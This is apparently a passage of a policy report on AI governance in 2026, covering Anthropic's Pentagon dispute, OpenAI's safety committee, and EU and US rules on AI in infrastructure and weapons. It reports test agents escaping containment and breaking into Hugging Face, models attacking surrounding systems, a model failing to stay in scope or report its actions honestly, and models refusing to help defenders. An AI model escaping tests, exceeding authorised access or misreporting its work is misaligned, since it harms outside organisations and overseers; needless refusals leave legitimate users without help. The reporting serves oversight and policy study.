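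Accounts differ on whether Anthropic lost the agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, which she attributed to the temporary injunction she had issued on 26 March.

Losing the contractors could have cost Anthropic far more. It told Lin that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut this estimate, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in a high number. Most of the measures behind the estimate were also in force for only four weeks before Lin blocked them. In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds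 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions. Anthropic has not shown publicly how the much narrower set of measures that survived caused losses it had projected for the full set.

The losses Lin could cite were smaller. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Amodei (2026) had tried to reassure customers on 5 March, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them because it applied only to their use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

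If Anthropic lost $5 billion in annual revenue, that would be about 8% of its annual revenue rate in July. The loss would be serious, but the rate had grown by about $56 billion in seven months. Some of that growth may have come from customers who admired the refusal, but the revenue figures do not separate them from customers who just wanted a good coding agent.

The dispute did not deter investors either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares fell the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply-chain risk. New shares often swing widely, so his remarks may have had little to do with the fall.

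The government also kept using Anthropic's technology. The military relied on Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model especially good at finding security flaws. The GSA had removed Claude from its AI platform on the day of Trump's order, but Lin's injunction stopped agencies from enforcing that order.

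The dispute also hurt companies that had no say in it. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some had to re-engineer products containing Claude. The Pentagon had to replace a model it had praised.

The dispute may make it more expensive for other suppliers to refuse. The government penalised Anthropic for keeping a restriction, whereas the penalty in the two-firm example fell on firms that dropped one. A supplier that wants similar limits now has to consider losing its sales to the Pentagon's contractors as well as its own Pentagon contract. Anthropic could absorb that loss because it was growing very fast, but a small drone software company with one large military customer probably could not.

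### Who made the decision

Amodei led the negotiations and announced the refusal on the company's behalf. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, joined him at the meeting with Hegseth. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, had no documented role in the decision.

The trust may still have made it easier for Amodei to refuse. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that the trust's mandate is explicitly not shareholder return, so the directors it appoints may be more willing than directors who answer to investors to accept a loss for the sake of safety. But an ordinary board might also have backed Amodei, because little of the company's revenue came directly from the Pentagon.

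Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on the day Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect without the old pledge to pause. Anthropic had dropped a promise that could have made it lose its lead over other developers, and it kept a restriction that affected a much smaller part of its business. But Amodei knew about the threat to designate the company when he refused two days later, so he was risking much more than $200 million. The decision also depended heavily on him, and a future chief executive might accept "all lawful uses".

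## OpenAI's safety committee and the agents that reached outside systems

Anthropic's refusal depended heavily on its chief executive. OpenAI has a safety committee of directors that can delay a model's release against management's wishes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI paused training twice, restricted one model and cancelled the release of another. It has not said whether the committee ordered any of these measures.

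### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he "was not consistently candid" with it, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

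The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it backed down without a court order. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and any employees who left with them, according to California Insider. The staff could have continued their work at Microsoft, leaving the directors in charge of a company with few employees.

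A safety committee that delays a release faces much less pressure from employees than a board that removes a popular leader. Few people would resign over a six-week delay, and some would welcome it. But a committee that wanted to block a product for a year, against the wishes of management and investors, might face the same kind of pressure as that board.

Much of this testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who now runs a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the court to remove Altman from the company's leadership. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

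Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by the internal board that examined new models before release. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. This is one former executive's account, but if it is right, OpenAI had the same weakness as Axon, where management could announce a product before the ethics board had discussed it.

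### A committee of directors

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members (OpenAI, 2024). He therefore had a say in its advice on products he was responsible for selling.

The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards and recommended changes to its own structure. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee in September 2024 and that the committee gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other three members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

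Senior managers brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. According to The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns*, the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". The wording leaves unclear whether the committee's four directors could stop a release that the other directors wanted.

### The promises to California and Delaware

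In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Before they let the change go ahead, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal and AI policy advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, has checked OpenAI's compliance with them. Several concern the committee:

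- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.
- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but can observe all meetings of the company's board.
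- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, a second director besides the chair must sit only on the Foundation's board.

The first promise could reverse a firm's decision. In the two-firm example, a firm that restricted AI access while the other did not lost more than its own share of the expected harm from accidents. A director who had to ignore the firm's profits would consider only the $100 million in expected harm, and would restrict access regardless of what the other firm did.

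It is hard for directors to think this way about a company whose profits they otherwise have to protect. In September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo is one of them, because Quora's chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer.

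The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. The Foundation says he will observe the company's board without a vote, so his appointment seems to fulfil the promise of a second separate director. His technical expertise should also make it harder for management to reassure the committee with a weak test.

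### Two requests for delay

Kolter said in an interview after the restructuring that the agreements largely confirmed the powers his committee already had. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions had held up a model before the final review on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. The committee has therefore used its power, whereas Axon's board could only vote and resign. But Kolter did not explain which models it delayed, for how long or why. He also testified two months before the Hugging Face breach, so neither request could have been a response to it.

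### Who works below the committee

The committee is separate from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that works under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding which precautions a model needs. The advisory group judges which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Management trains and tests the models and puts the safeguards in place. The committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, oversees all of this and can demand more safeguards.

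The safety committee depends on information from the people it is supposed to check. Its members are part-time and may not notice when nobody has run a test they need, even if they read the test reports carefully. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

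In August 2026, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This could bring safety specialists closer to the engineers, but it could also leave the committee without an obvious team to question.

### The July breach

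About two weeks before the breach, the US government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) attributed the request to security concerns. Customer approval controls who can use a finished product, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on OpenAI's own tests. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

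OpenAI had several warnings. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand the significance of that access. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents caused an outage on 4 July, the company fixed some faults and resumed testing within days.

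The agents broke into Hugging Face the following weekend. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found out on 20 July and announced it the next day.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. Uber made a similar choice when it switched off the Volvo's own emergency brakes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight. Still, running the earlier monitors would mainly have required computing power.

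The committee's best-known power, halting a release, was of little use here because the model caused harm during testing. The committee's formal responsibilities also cover how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked how the company isolated its tests. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. It is also unclear whether its right of approval covers tests, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

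### Pauses, restarts and a cancelled release

The table lists OpenAI's main decisions from July to September 2026. In most cases, the public record names only the company.

| Date | Decision | Who is on record | What is unknown about the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | Resume cybersecurity tests after an outage | OpenAI, without naming a decision-maker | Whether it knew about the earlier escapes |
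| 7 August | Slow down work on Astra, the next major model | OpenAI, citing its Preparedness Framework | Whether it asked for the slowdown |
| By 18 August | Pause some training for two weeks | OpenAI | Whether it set or approved the length |
| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | OpenAI | Whether the restart needed its consent |
| 1 September | Approve Astra for release, with its hacking abilities restricted | OpenAI; two of its researchers briefed reporters | Whether it reviewed the final safeguards |
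| Late September | Halt training of some advanced models | OpenAI | Whether it ordered the halt or only heard about it |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI; its head of safety systems explained the decision | Whether it formally requested a delay |

The August slowdown began when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards. But Not For Private Gain notes that the framework did not specify those safeguards, so OpenAI had to work them out under pressure.

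After the breach, OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on which employees can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Leaving this decision to staff is sensible, because part-time directors could hardly meet in half an hour. The committee's main role in emergencies is therefore to check beforehand that the rules are good and that staff follow them.

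OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra in September but reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to follow in October, but OpenAI shelved it one day before its annual developers' conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. She described a trade-off between the two, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A model needs some persistence to be useful, but one that never gives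 up may go beyond what it has permission to do.

OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 internally. The July breach happened in a test, so shelving a model does not protect outsiders from it if the company still runs it.

### What the silence about the committee means

The only role OpenAI has publicly described for the committee in these events was overseeing the investigation into the breach. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced that Astra was ready.

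This does not prove that the committee was passive. Managers who expect it to use its veto may stop a model first, and Kolter's testimony shows that the committee can cause a delay just by asking for more data. But if it did demand the August pause, OpenAI had good reason to say so, because critics were asking whether anyone independent was in charge.

The restarts are more informative than the pauses, because management has its own reasons to pause after a public embarrassment. An independent committee is most valuable when managers want to start again. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and halted some of its advanced training again about a month later. If the committee approved the restart, its standard may have been too low. If nobody asked the committee, its right of approval is narrower than the attorneys general may have thought.

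In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for a seemingly unilateral decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. The Foundation's committee only partly addresses this objection, because the public cannot see its reasons or replace its members. A government body would be more accountable, but it would need the same test results and enough specialists to understand them.

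### What the delays cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote that its response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The Business Times reported in August that the company's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. A rough estimate is possible by adding some assumptions, all of them invented:

- An OpenAI spokesperson said Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. If the delay was four weeks and Astra would have raised revenue by 10%, OpenAI gave up about $310 million.
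- OpenAI considers sales to companies that defend themselves against cyberattacks a critical source of revenue. If these sales could have reached $2 billion a year, and the limits on Astra held back half of them for three months, the cost was $250 million.
- OpenAI moved staff from research to security and safety. If 500 people at $1 million a year each changed jobs for two months, it spent about $80 million on work it had not planned.

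The total is $640 million, or 1.6% of annual revenue. Doubling every assumption about sales and staff would raise it to several per cent, because the effects of a longer delay, a larger gain from Astra and bigger cybersecurity sales multiply. Shelving GPT-6.1 probably added less to the total than losing an entire product would have, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra and two other models OpenAI had introduced the week before.

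The estimate leaves out any loss of OpenAI's competitive position. If rivals used those weeks to catch up, the delay could have cost OpenAI much more than the missing sales. But Anthropic and Google had similar incidents to deal with, and Anthropic later slowed down too.

Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face fight the attack, so the company turned to an open-source Chinese model. Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes stop harmless tasks too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that these could include tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A company defending itself needs many of the same abilities as an attacker, so OpenAI will find it difficult to stop attacks without also blocking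 legitimate work.

### Outside assessors

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic had made a similar commitment. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four research organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
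| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. OpenAI found that some of the misbehaviour behind the July breach had grown more common during this stage, so METR is right to examine it.

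The agreement with Apollo is the best documented. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

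That last rule is valuable because it lets readers see a refusal. But they learn much less from a refusal than they would from the finding itself, and an employee may hesitate to talk when the company decides what Apollo can repeat.

Critics quickly pointed out that these terms were not employee-like. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. None of the assessors can read employees' Slack messages. Internal messages are a good place to find gaps like the one in July, when some employees had noticed warning signs that others did not know about.

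OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. It also presented the assessments as part of its commitments under a White House accord it signed in September. Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's earlier promise.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could approve team members in many cases and give each assessor different terms. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the article's example of the July breach investigation is fair. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missed key details.

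In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. He wrote that the company had interpreted the assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

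Without such a request, outsiders cannot judge who is right. Chen may well have described the access accurately, but it could still be too narrow for Apollo's task, which includes judging whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. If a model learned to do so at an earlier stage, a thorough study of the largest run might not reveal it. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

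Even with full access, the assessors could not stop a release, but their reports could strengthen the committee because it has no staff of its own. For example, the Foundation could require Apollo to brief Kolter before management, and the committee could refuse to approve a model until the assessors have seen what they asked for.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face breach on the day the company announced its assessors. The foundation is the nonprofit whose committee was supposed to prevent such failures. Bonta had negotiated the promises about that committee a year earlier.

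According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. He called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure is based on what OpenAI told his office about losing control of agents during tests, and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

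OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

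Pusateri has a point, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have also had models enter other organisations' systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's breach was larger, and the other companies' breaches do not excuse it for mishandling signs of trouble that its staff had seen for weeks.

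The fines could be trivial, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the company and the Foundation would owe $200,000 each. It might instead count, for instance, each customer who saw a misleading statement, and the total could then be far higher. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works.

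Such an order would set conditions for tests as well as releases, which the committee apparently did not do before July. A judge could fine OpenAI for ignoring the conditions. But lawsuits are slow, and OpenAI may replace the models and tests in question several times before a judge rules.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's models had also reached other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain attributes the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to test environments that an outside supplier had misconfigured, whereas OpenAI's agents got past barriers meant to contain them. Fixing a misconfiguration is usually easier than containing a model that looks for ways around properly configured barriers.

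Even so, Anthropic went further in one respect, because its November pause delayed its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's August pause stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

The two companies also stopped at different stages of development. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had already paid to train the model and could continue to use it internally. Anthropic held back a model it had not yet begun to pretrain, so the model could not escape from a test in the meantime. But an early delay holds up every later step, and may prove unnecessary if the finished model would have behaved well. OpenAI at least had test results showing that GPT-6.1 was worse than the model it was meant to replace.

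Amodei himself announced Anthropic's pause and explained what the company would lose by it. Outsiders therefore know more about his reasons than about who at OpenAI decided to stop training or when that person would have agreed to resume.

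## Laws and government rules on AI in machinery, infrastructure and weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to slow down in 2026, but their competitors did not have to. A public rule can bind competitors too, which is how both firms in the two-firm example end up better off. This works only if the rule covers every serious competitor and makes breaking it worse for a firm than complying. The six rules in this table differ widely in which competitors they cover and how strongly they deter violations.

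| Rule | What it restricts | Who must approve | Consequence of a breach | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | AI connected to industrial plants | The plant's operator | None | Since December 2025 |
| EU AI Act | AI with a safety role in infrastructure or regulated products | For infrastructure, the supplier itself | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, 2 August 2028 for products |
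| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components | An outside testing body, if a safety function can keep learning | Penalties set by each country | 20 January 2027 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that can select and attack targets alone | Three senior defence officials, at two stages | No fine; a matter for the chain of command | Since 2012, revised in 2023 |
| White House accord | Advanced models from six companies | Nobody outside the company | None | Since 29 September 2026 |
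| Illinois SB 315 | Safety practices of the largest AI developers | Nobody; an auditor checks compliance each year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### American advice for plants and grids

The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is not legally binding, though an operator that ignores it might have to justify that choice to an insurer or a court after an accident. The guidance is useful mainly because it describes in some detail what a careful operator would do.

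CISA recommends one-way data transfers and also advises giving the AI its own identity in the plant's logs, separate from those of staff and other machines. Without this, investigators might not be able to tell whether a person or the AI changed a setting.

CISA wants operators to limit how far AI can control equipment without a person involved, but it does not ask for approval of every command. Where AI changes the control logic, the plant can bring in a person when a reading crosses a safety threshold, a second sensor gives a different result, or the process changes state. As with Claude Code, people will probably pay more attention to a few such decisions than to constant requests.

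CISA advises plant operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system may perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to plan how staff would bypass the AI. This only works if someone still knows how to run the plant by hand. CISA warns that people lose that skill when they rely on AI, and suggests training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or what they can see and hear.

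Keeping a fallback reduces the savings from AI, because the operator has to maintain the old control system and keep people trained to use it. In a hypothetical example from CISA, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The company should also budget for the fallback.

Operators who want to follow the advice may still not know how much testing is enough. CISA notes that most international technical standards for AI are meant for ordinary business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety certifications that plants require. Makers of humanoid robots have a similar problem.

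### European law

The EU's AI Act binds any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Of the systems it permits, it regulates those it classes as high-risk most strictly. These include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

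The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make it keep logs, and protect it against errors and attacks. The supplier must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They should also know that people tend to trust automated advice too much.

Human oversight in this sense is a weaker requirement than human approval. A controller could adjust a valve a thousand times an hour without anyone approving each change, as long as a competent person can see what it is doing and intervene.

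For AI in infrastructure, the supplier assesses whether the system meets these requirements. No outside body has to approve the system before it is sold, so the law relies heavily on the threat of a fine afterwards.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days before the first deadline and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay gives suppliers more time to comply, but they can also use it to sell systems that don't meet the new requirements. Systems already on the market when the requirements start generally have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly.

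The EU's Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to examine safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning they can change after the machine leaves the factory. A learning control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and area of movement. The machine must also record data on its safety decisions, and the maker must ensure these records are kept for a year.

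If a humanoid robot used such a system to avoid hitting people, its maker would need the outside examination before selling it in the EU. But lawyers can argue about whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before the sale. If it doesn't, a maker could avoid the examination by freezing the model.

### An AI controller for a water plant

Suppose a town's waterworks wants an AI system to predict demand and then set the pumps and the chlorine dose. The town may waste electricity or lose water pressure if the system sets the pumps wrong, and people may become ill if it gets the chlorine dose wrong. The numbers that follow are invented.

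WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed CISA's advice on to water utilities the day after its release, with a warning that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. If a utility follows that advice by only letting data leave the plant, the AI can study the pumps but cannot run them. The utility could have an operator enter the AI's recommendations by hand, which is safer but slower, or it could open a link that accepts only pump speeds within a fixed range.

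Chlorine needs stricter limits. A conventional controller could keep it between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre, whatever the AI requests. An operator would have to approve any dose change of more than 10%, and would take over if two chlorine sensors disagreed. If the AI's demand forecasts were wrong by more than 20% for an hour, the pumps would return to their old schedule. Once a month, the staff would practise running the plant without AI.

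If the utility did none of this, CISA could not fine it. American drinking-water law would still apply, but the utility might not learn that its controller was unsafe until it had pumped bad water to the town.

In the EU, the supplier would first have to decide whether the system is high-risk. A system that only reduces the electricity used for pumping probably isn't, unless a failure could endanger people. One that doses chlorine probably is, because its failure could make people ill. However, the AI Act's introductory text describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, so a supplier could claim that a chlorine controller is simply part of running a waterworks and therefore not a safety component.

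If the system is high-risk, the supplier completes the documentation, checks its own compliance and registers the system. The utility has to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it appears dangerous. The maximum fine for a supplier is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a supplier with €200 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million. For small companies the lower figure applies, so a startup with €10 million in turnover would risk at most €300,000.

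The Machinery Regulation could also require an outside examination if the supplier sold the pumps and controller together and a learning system performed a safety function. If the conventional controller enforces the chlorine limits instead, the supplier has a good argument that the AI performs no safety function. European law therefore gives the supplier a financial reason to adopt this separation, which CISA can only recommend.

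### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main US rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each shot.

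A weapon covered by the directive needs a senior review in addition to the ordinary weapons review. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development. Before the military can field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

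The 2023 version exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, such as many homing missiles
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, if they target objects and not people
- supervised systems that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

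The directive doesn't cover cyber operations. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's power grid on its own would not need this review, even if it caused physical damage.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review, so either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or every one that did had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

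### From advice to a compulsory review

Some of the standards behind the current directive came from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group of outside experts. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the board for ethical principles on AI after Google employees protested over Project Maven (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). In October 2019, after 15 months of work, the board, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

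Members of the Defense Innovation Board disagreed most visibly about the requirement that the military be able to switch off an AI system that escalated a conflict unintentionally. Some thought the draft left too much to chance, so the final text specified that either a human or an automatic mechanism must be able to switch the system off. According to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, board member Danny Hillis warned that AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules". The board also accepted that people could not supervise every decision once the military used AI on a large scale.

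The Pentagon adopted a version of the five principles in February 2020, though it could have ignored the board's advice, just as Axon could ignore its ethics board. The 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to comply with the adopted principles. An advisory board can therefore have a lasting effect if someone with authority turns its advice into a rule.

The senior review has far more formal power than Axon's board had, because any one of the three officials can stop a weapon by withholding approval. But the officials are less independent. They serve the administration that wants the weapons, and one of them, Emil Michael, led the Pentagon's side in the dispute with Anthropic. Axon's board members could resign and publish their reasons, but an official who objects to a secret weapon may never be able to explain why publicly. The officials also can't stop a weapon if the deputy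 secretary waives the review.

### The directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, Trump's memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell on 3 September, and the public record does not make clear whether the Pentagon met it.

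Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, asking how he would protect American troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set requirements in law for reviewing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could no longer abolish those requirements by rewriting its own policy.

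The definitions are also in dispute. CSIS argues that software increasingly matters more than the drone that fires, and wants the rules to treat the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. This would close a gap. If AI draws up a list of targets and an officer approves them all in a minute, the missile fired at them still attacks only targets an operator has selected, so it may not need the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

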